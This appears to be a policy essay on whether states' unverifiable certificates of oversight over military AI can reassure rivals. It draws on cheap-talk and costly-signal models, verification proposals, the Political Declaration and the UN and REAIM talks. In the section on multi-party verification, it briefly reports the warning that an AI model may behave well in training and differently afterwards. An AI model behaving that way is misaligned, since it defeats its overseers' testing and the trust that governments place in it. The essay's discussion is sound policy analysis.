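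Nobody routinely checks the content of those rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization's audits concern civil aviation, and Article 3(d) does not require a state to report how its air force complies. Other states can bring a dispute to the organisation's council, but they must supply the evidence. Australia and the Netherlands did so after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had breached a separate article, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The case shows that states can sometimes enforce a duty on another state's armed forces without inspecting them, though it took almost 11 years and a major criminal investigation.

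MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar clause in Article 3(3), which excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other state ships on non-commercial service. Each party must still adopt measures to ensure that these ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations. This clause also creates no duty to report. Port officials can inspect a foreign merchant ship's pollution certificates, but foreign warships are immune.

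Even so, a national legislature can make such a duty effective. In 1987, the US Congress required Navy ships to follow MARPOL's rules on garbage, including its ban on dumping plastics. Congress extended the deadline because the Navy needed more time, but even without foreign inspectors, the Navy eventually fitted its ships with machines that compress plastic waste for storage on board.

A certificate for military AI would go further than either clause, because the state would have to make a formal statement about its compliance. But both clauses deal with side effects of military activity, while rivals often worry about military AI because of the capability itself. Outsiders can notice side effects such as a near miss between aircraft or an oil slick, and a navy loses little fighting power by storing its rubbish. The precedents fit better where AI creates similar side effects, such as a drone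 straying into an airliner's path. A duty of due regard would make sense there, and other states would often see when a military had failed to meet it.

### Reasons to keep weapons under command

Governments also have selfish reasons to oversee their weapons. Commanders don't want drones that attack friendly troops or that an enemy can confuse with cheap decoys, and political leaders don't want software to start a war. Russia's paper lists several ways to keep weapons under human control, including making them more reliable, testing them in real operating conditions, limiting their targets and area of operation, and keeping the ability to switch them off. Some of these resemble the requirements of the Pentagon's directive, even though neither government accepts the other's supervision. If both governments would take these steps anyway out of self-interest, they have less reason to lie when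 they certify them.

Yet a weapon that is completely reliable for its user can still do terrible harm to others. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako gives the example of Russian drones that operators in Ukraine guide through fibre-optic cables. The cable resists jamming and lets the operator abort an attack at any time. This is the kind of control that Russia recommends, and a certificate of effective human control over these drones could have been true. Russian forces have nevertheless used them to attack civilians deliberately. Mako cites 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, with casualties up 120% on the previous year.

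Self-interest can also weaken in a race, because a state that thinks it is falling behind may accept a higher risk of malfunction to field a weapon sooner. Russia does not want international talks to cover "reliability, explainability and traceability" because it considers these ideas subjective, although its own methods of control include reliability. That position would make it hard to agree on a standard for judging Russian certificates.

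A rival still benefits somewhat from evidence that a state's weapons obey their commanders, because an accidental attack could start a war that neither side wants. The self-interest argument is most persuasive on this narrow subject, where the two states' interests overlap. It gives much less reason to expect a state to give up a reliable weapon that its rival fears.

### The political cost of a false certificate

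In a democracy, a government that signs a false certificate risks exposure by people it doesn't control. Legislators can compare the certificate with earlier reports to them, auditors can examine projects, courts can sometimes order the release of documents, and journalists can publish leaks. Auditors have already criticised how Pentagon projects apply AI guidelines. How strongly the risk of exposure deters lying depends on how likely exposure is and how severe the penalty would be, and supporters argue that both are high in a democracy.

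The argument draws on research on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for failing to do what they said they would do abroad. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, leaders who back down from a public threat suffer politically, so leaders who are bluffing have more reason to avoid making one. An opponent can therefore learn something about a leader's resolve from a public threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs and can therefore send more credible signals.

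Later scholars doubted how often this happens. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg reviewed about a dozen crises between great powers in 2012 and found little evidence that audience costs decided them. A certificate avoids part of the first criticism, because it is a written claim about definite facts and leaves less room for reinterpretation than a vague threat. It is more vulnerable to the second, because many voters might forgive a government for misleading an adversary about a weapon they believe keeps them safe.

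Secrecy is an even bigger problem. An audience can't punish a lie that it never discovers, and governments classify the programmes that a rival most wants to know about. Supporters can answer that people who know about a secret programme, such as the members of Congress who receive classified reports, might leak. That risk may deter some officials from signing a false certificate, but a rival can't observe how worried they are. A leak after ten years also wouldn't help a rival that had relied on the certificate in the meantime.

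The argument is much weaker in closed political systems. Jessica Weeks showed in 2008 that some autocrats also face audience costs, because powerful insiders can remove them. But those insiders may have approved the secret programme themselves and would then have little reason to punish the leader for hiding it. Independent courts, auditors and newspapers would also be unlikely to expose it.

Certificates between an open state and a closed one would therefore be lopsided. Coe and Vaynman note that open societies are easier to monitor from outside, and that during the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. The United States therefore favoured cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted. Breaking Defense (2023) reported a related worry at the State Department, that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hold back the countries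 that actually complied. This objection is stronger against self-certification than against inspection, because inspectors might catch the countries that did not comply.

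## The case that an unverifiable certificate tells rivals nothing

A government that does not fear exposure loses almost nothing by signing a false certificate. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it. The case against self-certification is that a state should ignore cheap talk from a rival, because the rival would send the same message whether or not it was true.

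### A model with two types of state

Suppose a state is one of two types. An overseeing state applies its stated rules to its military AI. A non-overseeing state either has no such rules or has rules that its forces ignore. The state knows its type, but its rival does not. The state either sends a certificate or stays silent. The rival then decides whether to ease off, for instance by delaying a weapon of its own, or to stay on guard.

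Suppose the rival gains 1 by easing off if the oversight is real, loses 4 by easing off if it is not, and gets 0 by staying on guard. Easing off then makes sense only if the rival thinks the chance that the oversight is real is above 80%. Before seeing a certificate, the rival puts that chance at 60%, so it stays on guard.

Assume for now that overseeing states always certify, and let q be the probability that a non-overseeing state certifies too. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the rival's belief after it sees a certificate is:

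0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q)

The numerator is the chance that the state is overseeing and certifies, and the denominator is the total chance that it certifies, whether or not it is overseeing.

| Chance that a non-overseeing state certifies (q) | Rival's belief that the oversight is real | Rival's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Stay on guard |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Stay on guard |
| 0.375 | 0.80 | Indifferent |
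| 0.1 | about 0.94 | Ease off |

If every state without oversight would sign a certificate, the rival learns nothing from one. If half of them would sign, the rival learns something, but not enough to change what it does. With these payoffs, a certificate affects the rival's conduct only if fewer than three in eight states without oversight would sign.

When lying carries no penalty, q should be close to 1. Every overseeing state signs, so a non-overseeing state that stays silent reveals its lack of oversight. If it signs, at worst the rival's beliefs don't change.

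Some overseeing states, quite possibly including the United States, might refuse to sign. If half of overseeing states refused on principle while 90% of non-overseeing states signed, a certificate would lower the rival's belief that the sender has oversight to about 0.45, so it would count slightly against the state that sent it. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate that a certificate's value as evidence depends on how much more often overseeing states sign than non-overseeing ones.

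### What makes lying expensive

A state that does not oversee its military AI has reason to lie if its gain from lying exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it would then suffer. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, it has reason to lie only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The rival does not know exactly how each state weighs these amounts, so q, the probability it assigns to such a state lying, can fall between 0 and 1. A q of 0.1 means the rival thinks nine in ten such states would find the lie too risky.

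Delaying the penalty weakens the deterrent. If leaders give a penalty ten years away half the weight of an immediate one, the loss of 40 counts as 20, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 50% to deter lying. Trust can also weaken the deterrent, because rivals believe certificates more readily when few states lie, so a successful lie brings a larger gain.

Late exposure is especially bad for the rival if the liar uses the time to get ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI, where each can gain by advancing in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so secret advances take less and less time. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, but only 5.74 months two years later. The deal can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than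 either country gains from cooperating. That holds for 18.9 months in the main example and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the deal is never viable if monitoring costs twice as much.

Gan presents the numbers as illustrative, and a pause demands far more of a state than oversight does, but the model still helps show what a bare certificate lacks. A bare certificate provides no monitoring, so by itself it doesn't make exposure more likely or bring it about sooner. The model also supports an opposing point, that the burden of verification can outweigh the benefits of a deal. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it may reveal, which were central to Coe and Vaynman's argument against intrusive inspection.

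### Costly signals

A state can make a claim more believable with a costly signal, an act or statement whose cost would deter it if the claim were false. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state can sink costs, which it bears immediately whatever it does later, or tie its hands, so that it bears costs only if it goes back on its word. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this work to a harder problem than oversight. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival.

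An expensive test range for military AI would be a sunk cost. Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs can reassure anyone in the case they study, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from appearing harmless than a restrained one and will pay the same price. They find the same weakness in costs paid in instalments, such as the yearly budget of an inspectorate. Spending on oversight is somewhat more reassuring than the spending they study, because a test range is part of what the certificate claims. Even a government that built one for show would have somewhere to test its weapons, though it could still keep its most worrying systems away from the range.

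A state could tie its hands by making it a crime for an official to sign a false certificate. Only officials who lie would risk punishment, which makes this a better signal. But, as with audience costs, the threat works only if somebody discovers the lie, and in many countries the prosecutor answers to the government that issued the certificate.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state can recover by behaving well. A state might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A deposit would make a false certificate of oversight more expensive but no easier to detect, because somebody would still need evidence about the state's military AI to decide whether the state had broken its commitment.

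Even an honest signal can go out of date, because leaders are replaced and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A certificate based on the American memorandum of 2024 could have been true when an official signed it but worthless as a guide by late 2026.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how rivals have nonetheless come to trust each other. A state wins trust through concessions that an untrustworthy state would not dare to make. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. In Kydd's account, such steps did much to convince Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. The size of the concession matters, because an aggressive state will copy a small one and even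 a trustworthy state may fear making a very large one. Signing a certificate is about as small a concession as a state can make, so an aggressive state would be willing to sign one too.

A rival can also learn from things a state does for other reasons. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about AI organisations, not states, suggests that it may be more useful to assess trustworthiness outside explicit commitments, partly because AI work is complex and hard to evaluate. It points to the "natural" signals that organisations give off in their ordinary work. A military's equivalents might include its testing budget, the staff it recruits and how it behaves after an accident.

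### When cheap talk does inform

Cheap talk can be informative when the sender and the receiver want similar things. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), give the example of a worker who tells an employer how able she is. If she would be unhappy in a job beyond her abilities, she has no reason to exaggerate, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her description is useless to the employer. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the sender wants others to believe it only if it is true.

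Some certificates might pass this test. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed uncrewed boats, and one certifies that its boats never fire without an officer's order. If the other navy believes this, it will let its ships pass closer. But if the boats do sometimes fire on their own, an accident could start a war, so the navy that owns them should want those ships to keep their distance and therefore has a reason not to sign the certificate.

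But the same certificate might also persuade the rival to delay its defences against the boats, and a navy with poor control over its boats would welcome that delay as much as any other navy. It would sign if it valued this advantage more than it feared an accident. The advantage is worth more in a more intense rivalry, so a rival can trust fewer certificates.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how communication becomes less informative as interests diverge. To adapt their best-known example to oversight, let the quality of a state's oversight run from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The rival wants its trust to match the true level, while the state wants that trust to exceed the true level by a small amount, b.

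If b is 0.1, a state can't credibly report its exact score, because every state would exaggerate and the rival would learn to discount the result. But a state can credibly say "weak" if its score is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above 0.3, and the rival will take these words to mean 0.15 and 0.65 on average. A state at 0.25 would like the rival to think 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by admitting that it is weak. A state at 0.35 would like the rival to think 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "strong". Once b reaches 0.25, even these two reports are no longer credible, and the rival can learn nothing from what the state says.

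Partial disclosure of this kind requires a message that a weak state is willing to send. A scheme in which every member signs the same certificate doesn't offer one. A graded form would let a government admit that it reviews only some of its systems. Rivals might learn more from that than from a uniform certificate of full oversight, but only if their interests were already fairly close to that government's.

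### False comfort and cover

A rival that understands cheap talk loses nothing by receiving it, but one that believes a certificate more than it should can be harmed. Suppose the rival in the model thinks q is 0.1 when every non-overseeing state actually signs. It eases off, expecting to be wrong about 6% of the time, but is wrong 40% of the time. With the payoffs above, it loses 1 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by ignoring the certificate.

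Professional intelligence analysts probably wouldn't make such a crude mistake. A finance ministry that wants to cut the defence budget might, and so might a legislature choosing between an expensive countermeasure and a reassuring document. The certifying state can also point to its certificate when others ask for better evidence, and say it has already reported.

The military exemption also lets a government hide a civilian project by reclassifying it as military. Strict civilian rules, such as a duty to let outsiders test a very capable model before release, would make this more tempting. The government could still truthfully certify afterwards that all its military AI is under national oversight.

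Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap and a partial remedy for it. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, and must keep the agency informed of the material's quantity and composition. A certificate scheme could likewise require a state to give notice when it moved a civilian AI project, or a large amount of computing power, to military control. Other members would not learn what the project did next, but they would know it had left civilian oversight.

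### The argument for multi-party verification

If a certificate is only as believable as the threat of exposure behind it, the natural remedy is to let other states or an international body test the claim. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that AI agreements in general need a way to verify compliance instead of relying on goodwill, because some governments will see an advantage in cheating. Most of the technical methods they review need years of research, but they argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. This approach is hard to apply to military AI, because physical access is what armed forces are least willing to give. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will for cooperation from the start.

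In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not had formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. They say outsiders have to verify both that a state's declared uses of AI are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. A certificate could at most supply the declaration.

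Their proposal has six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. Even if each layer had only a 5% chance of exposing a lie, six fully independent layers would together expose it about 26% of the time. That would be just enough to deter the state that stood to gain 10 and lose 40.

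The real figures are unknown, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the layers that rely on chips and sensors until research advances. Their scheme also covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so it would not cover a small targeting model that an army trained on a few machines.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast current AI commitments, which focus on self-verification, with the "rigorous multi-party verification processes" they consider essential for military uses. They assert this in a single sentence, but other parts of their paper help support it. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

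They also warn that an AI model may behave well during training and differently afterwards, so its own government can't be sure what it will do. The model with two types of state leaves this possibility out. A government might sign a certificate in good faith and be wrong, and no penalty for lying would deter it, because it would believe the certificate was true. Foreign testers might notice something the state's own testers had missed, though they would have no better instruments.

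Fujimoto and Benz admit that verification would be hard to obtain. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biological research has both civilian and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Their argument therefore supports the need for verification better than it explains how states could achieve it.

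The most detailed rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject the voluntary submission of chips for monitoring because they expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding some. Under their draft, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

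Military data centres would not be exempt from this, though Article VII of the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The commentary acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but says others would still have to verify that their data centres were not doing dangerous AI work. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no military exemption either. If a majority of its executive council approved a challenge inspection, the state concerned would have 24 hours to open the suspected site.

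These drafts are designed to detect large training runs rather than to verify oversight, and training below a set amount of computation would need no approval. Inspectors might find a secret project to build a superintelligence and still not know whether a general had approved the software in a drone. Scher and colleagues also need a very high standard of proof because they want to prevent a catastrophe that a single successful cheat could cause. A rival that only wants to know whether a state tests its weapons could accept weaker proof.

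### A statement that others can disprove

A state that signs a certificate can be caught in a lie even if nobody believes the certificate, while a government that has said nothing about its military AI can't. Suppose a defence minister certifies that no autonomous weapon has entered service since January without a named committee's approval. If that is false, one leaked document could show that the state lied to the other members. They would find it easier to act together against a proven lie than against a secret programme that broke no promise. In the terms of the model, signing increases the loss from exposure, so the certificate is no longer quite cheap talk.

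How much this helps depends on the certificate's wording. Nobody could disprove a certificate that a state's military AI is under "appropriate" oversight, but a claim about a named committee and a date is either true or false. A government with something to hide will press for vague wording, so rivals may learn more from its resistance to precise wording than from its signature.

Deterring a false certificate also depends on evidence from other sources. If a rival's intelligence services have a 10% chance of exposing the lie, the loss from exposure has to be more than ten times the gain from lying to deter it. Few penalties between great powers are likely to be that large. The certificate does at least make a specific claim that those services can test and that an official who knows it is false can contradict.

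## The case for reports as confidence-building, and the Political Declaration

Rivals can end up at war through a misunderstanding even when neither side lies, and a report that nobody can verify may still help prevent that. People who take the middle view of certificates therefore treat them as confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or practices meant to reduce misperception without proof of compliance. They accept that a dishonest government would sign too, but they rely on even bitter rivals wanting to avoid a war that neither has chosen.

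### What a report can do without proof

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made the case for confidence-building measures in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They worry that the limits of machine learning could increase the risk of inadvertent conflict, and suggest common standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. They don't think such measures would solve every problem.

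*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests that militaries could be more open about how they test AI, mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or keep them out of certain areas. They could also agree on rules for autonomous ships and aircraft like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which committed the US and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks on each other's ships, and to meet every year to discuss how the agreement was working. A captain could see whether the other ship was following those rules. A report on oversight has to build confidence in another way, because nobody outside a defence ministry can see whether its officials reviewed a piece of software properly.

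Reports could build confidence by helping a rival interpret an incident. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an armed drone crosses a border and starts to circle, and the state below thinks an attack and a malfunction are equally likely. The drone's owner has published a report explaining that its drones circle and then fly home when they lose contact with their operators. The state below might now expect circling in 80% of malfunctions but only 20% of attacks, so seeing the drone circle would raise its estimate of the chance of a malfunction from 50% to 80%. Without the report, it might not know whether circling made a malfunction more likely. An attacker could exploit this by telling its drones to circle first. If it did so in half of its attacks, the chance of a malfunction would be about 62%, so the report would still help, but less. A certificate of human oversight alone would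 not help in this case, because it would not describe what a drone does when it loses contact.

Regular reports also provide a baseline for noticing changes in policy. If a state reports one year that senior officials review every autonomous weapon, and drops the word "every" the next year, a rival can ask why. The United States publishes enough for outsiders to notice some changes without such reports, such as the cancellation of the 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. With a more secretive state, a change of wording in a report might be the only public sign that policy has changed.

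A report can also name the office to call after an incident, which is useful even if the rest of the report is false. But states can set up a contact channel without a wider reporting scheme. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed in October to a proposed US–Chinese alert system for AI issues that threaten national security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

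Finally, reports can spread good practice. A small defence ministry with no procedure for reviewing AI can copy one that another state has published. UNIDIR ran five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, at which governments shared strategies and policies. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina writes that governments reported progress since 2024 in areas such as procurement and legal review, and she credits regular regional dialogue with helping to bring this about. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the governments were describing their own progress and UNIDIR was assessing meetings it had organised. The consultations also showed large gaps in expertise and resources, so some states would struggle to write a useful report even if they had nothing to hide.

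Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). A public pledge can constrain a government if others would notice a breach, so a detailed report could be slightly more credible than a statement that carries no penalty if it proves false.

Reports can also create misunderstandings. A reader who applied the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, for instance, would think France's Defence Ethics Committee had ruled out more than it has. A common format with agreed definitions would help. The Political Declaration shows how much progress a group of mostly friendly states has made without one.

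### What the Political Declaration contains

The United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Before other states endorsed it that November, the United States revised the text and removed a measure on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

The final text has ten measures, none of them legally binding. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), an article on the website of the US military academy at West Point, prints them with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop the declaration. The declaration covers all military AI capabilities, including payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, so its scope is much wider than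 Directive 3000.09's.

The opening measure is general. States should make sure their armed forces adopt the principles. They should then take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use military AI in line with their obligations under international law. As Steene and Jenks explain, legal reviews are only an example. A state could instead train its forces in the law of armed conflict or set up a way to report violations. If a state declared that it follows this measure, a rival would therefore not know whether lawyers had reviewed a particular weapon.

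Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The commentary gives the Pentagon's senior review as an example. The declaration doesn't define high consequence or say how senior the officials must be. The measure doesn't cover how forces use a system once they have it, but others do. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care, and those who use a system or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand what it can and cannot do. The training is partly meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

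Three measures concern design. States should take steps to minimise unintended bias, give each system explicit, well-defined uses, and make its data sources, methods and documentation auditable by their own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks stress that the last measure doesn't require anyone outside the defence establishment to be able to understand or check this material.

The remaining measures deal with failure. States should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should monitor it to check that its critical safety features haven't degraded. They should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commentary recommends stricter testing and safeguards where a failure would do more damage, but leaves each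 state to judge what that means in practice.

Endorsing these measures required little change from the United States. It already had senior reviews, and the measure on bias comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Endorsement probably required more of states that had no policy on military AI, and an outsider might learn more about their intentions from it. But a state could endorse the declaration without having written a policy, and might never write one.

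### Who endorsed it, and what they have published

Support grew quickly at first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and the number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. It had reached 54 by March 2024, and by late November 2024 the State Department listed 58. These included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia or India.

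Endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This is the closest the declaration comes to a certificate, and it falls well short of one. Each state decides what information is appropriate. The text sets no deadline or common format and names no body to receive the information. A state can publish one paragraph and claim to have kept the promise, and nobody is responsible for checking whether states publish anything at all.

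The United States hosted the first plenary meeting of the endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then, so some of the countries present must not have endorsed it. The endorsing states planned three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups could have produced a reporting template, but they have not published one.

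There is no public record of another plenary since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, nor of a formal American withdrawal from the declaration. Officials may still meet privately. But the process depended heavily on the State Department, which developed the text, collected the endorsements and called the first plenary. No secretariat exists to carry on the work if the department has lost interest.

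The endorsing states also have no common series of implementation reports. They have mostly published rules for their own forces, such as the Pentagon's directive and Britain's JSP 936, which came out a year after the declaration. These rules are much more informative than an endorsement alone. A reader can compare the declaration's measure on senior oversight with the directive and see which American officials must approve which weapons. But the directive does not show how many weapons they approved or rejected. The Pentagon would probably have published it without the declaration, since its first edition dates from 2012.

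The declaration has given states a shared list of good practices, but it has produced little new information about what those states do. The texts that followed it elsewhere have the same weakness.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a Blueprint for Action with more specific principles, but China did not. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026, when Spain hosted it in A Coruña. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 states that signed the final text.

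The summit texts, the Political Declaration and the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI all encourage some kind of exchange, but none requires states to report.

| Text | What states are to share | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action (2023) | Good practices and lessons learned | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "Appropriate information" on implementation | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
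| Seoul blueprint (2024) | Information on good practices | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution 80/58 (2025) | Views, at a three-day meeting | Voted against | Did not oppose or abstain | Voted against |
| A Coruña text (2026) | Information on national oversight, where consistent with national security | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The A Coruña text is the closest of these to a report on oversight, but none of the three powers signed it. The wording may not be the main reason, since the United States had accepted a similar promise in its own declaration and changed its position after a new administration took office. This means a reporting scheme can lose its most important member after an election, even if the scheme stays the same.

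The summits may still be useful as a place to compare policies. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent commission set up by the first summit, published its recommendations in September 2025. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations wanted future summits to give more help with implementation, including practical guidance. But many governments told Afina and her colleagues that they would rather negotiate at the UN and did not want the summits to compete with it.

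### The UN talks on military AI

The UN has a wider membership than the summits but has moved slowly. In 2024, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

The resulting report, from June 2025, is the closest thing to a worldwide set of national statements on military AI. Only 31 member states, about one in six, sent one. A similar request on autonomous weapons a year earlier drew submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on those weapons or are better able to address them. A government that sent no statement on military AI may therefore have no policy yet, and a rival should be careful about reading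 its silence as concealment.

The report includes confidence-building among the topics for future talks. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, also encouraged states to develop transparency and confidence-building measures within their regions, adapted to the particular problems of AI. Regional measures have some appeal because neighbours are the states most likely to misread each other's drones. They would do less for the United States and China, which belong to different regions. Guterres also wanted an inclusive process devoted to military AI as a whole.

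States took a small step towards this in resolution 80/58, which arranged informal talks in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

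At the talks, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, experts described military uses of AI, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States did not attend, so other governments could not question it about its system. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered several non-binding measures, including information exchanges, as well as a binding ban on AI in targeting. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants did not agree on a particular measure, but most thought that further talks would be useful. The resolution also asked the UN's disarmament office for a factual summary, which records the discussion but does not assess what any government said.

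On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. According to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The full General Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. The dialogue could take up national reports, which would go further than the UN has so far, but it wouldn't oblige states to submit them.

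The UN talks on autonomous weapons are further along and might supply some of the vocabulary a common report would need. In 2025, most states in those talks came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though India and Israel had reservations. The United States accepted that control and judgment are useful guides to complying with the law, but denied that the law already requires them. If a common report used the phrase, every state would at least face the same question of who exercises control over a weapon and when.

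However, those talks work by consensus, so any single state can block a decision (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Even if states reach an accord by their 2028 deadline, agreed definitions would probably come too late for the first reports of any scheme that started soon.

### Whether like-minded states reassure only each other

Most states that endorsed the Political Declaration are allies or partners of the United States. Many already train together and share intelligence, and few plan for war against each other. China and Russia, the rivals that most need reassurance, have not endorsed it. Critics can fairly object that the declaration mainly reassures states that already trusted each other.

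One reply is that rivals can read a public document without joining the declaration. If Britain publishes its rules for military AI, Chinese analysts can study them as easily as Canadian analysts can, and can use them as a baseline in later years. This is a stronger argument for publication than for the group of states behind the declaration. Outsiders do not hear what members tell each other in private, and cannot question members as other members can. They also owe nothing in return, so a member may wonder why it should inform a rival that keeps its own rules secret.

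Allies can also use the information. When two air forces fly drones in the same operation, each needs to know when the other's drones may fire without human approval and how to stop them. An ally can ask for proof, and may refuse to fly with a partner that won't provide it. But allies can exchange this kind of detail through NATO or military staff talks, and it would often be too sensitive for a public report.

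Supporters can also argue that good practice spreads from a group of friendly states to others. Early growth seems to support this, since 15 states joined within weeks of the first announcement. But only four joined between the plenary in March 2024 and the end of November, and none of the major powers outside the group has changed its position, which suggests that most of the states that were easy to persuade had already joined.

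The best evidence against the objection comes from outside the declaration. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could verify the other's practice, but both had an obvious interest in preventing a machine from starting a nuclear war. Rivals can therefore exchange an unverified assurance if it is narrow enough and serves them both. It is much harder to establish whether the 2024 affirmation changed anyone's beliefs or plans.

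The form of the exchange seems to matter as well. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions. Yet in December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Governments may reject a commitment in a UN text even when they have already made it on their own, so their votes against UN texts don't show that they would refuse every exchange with a rival.

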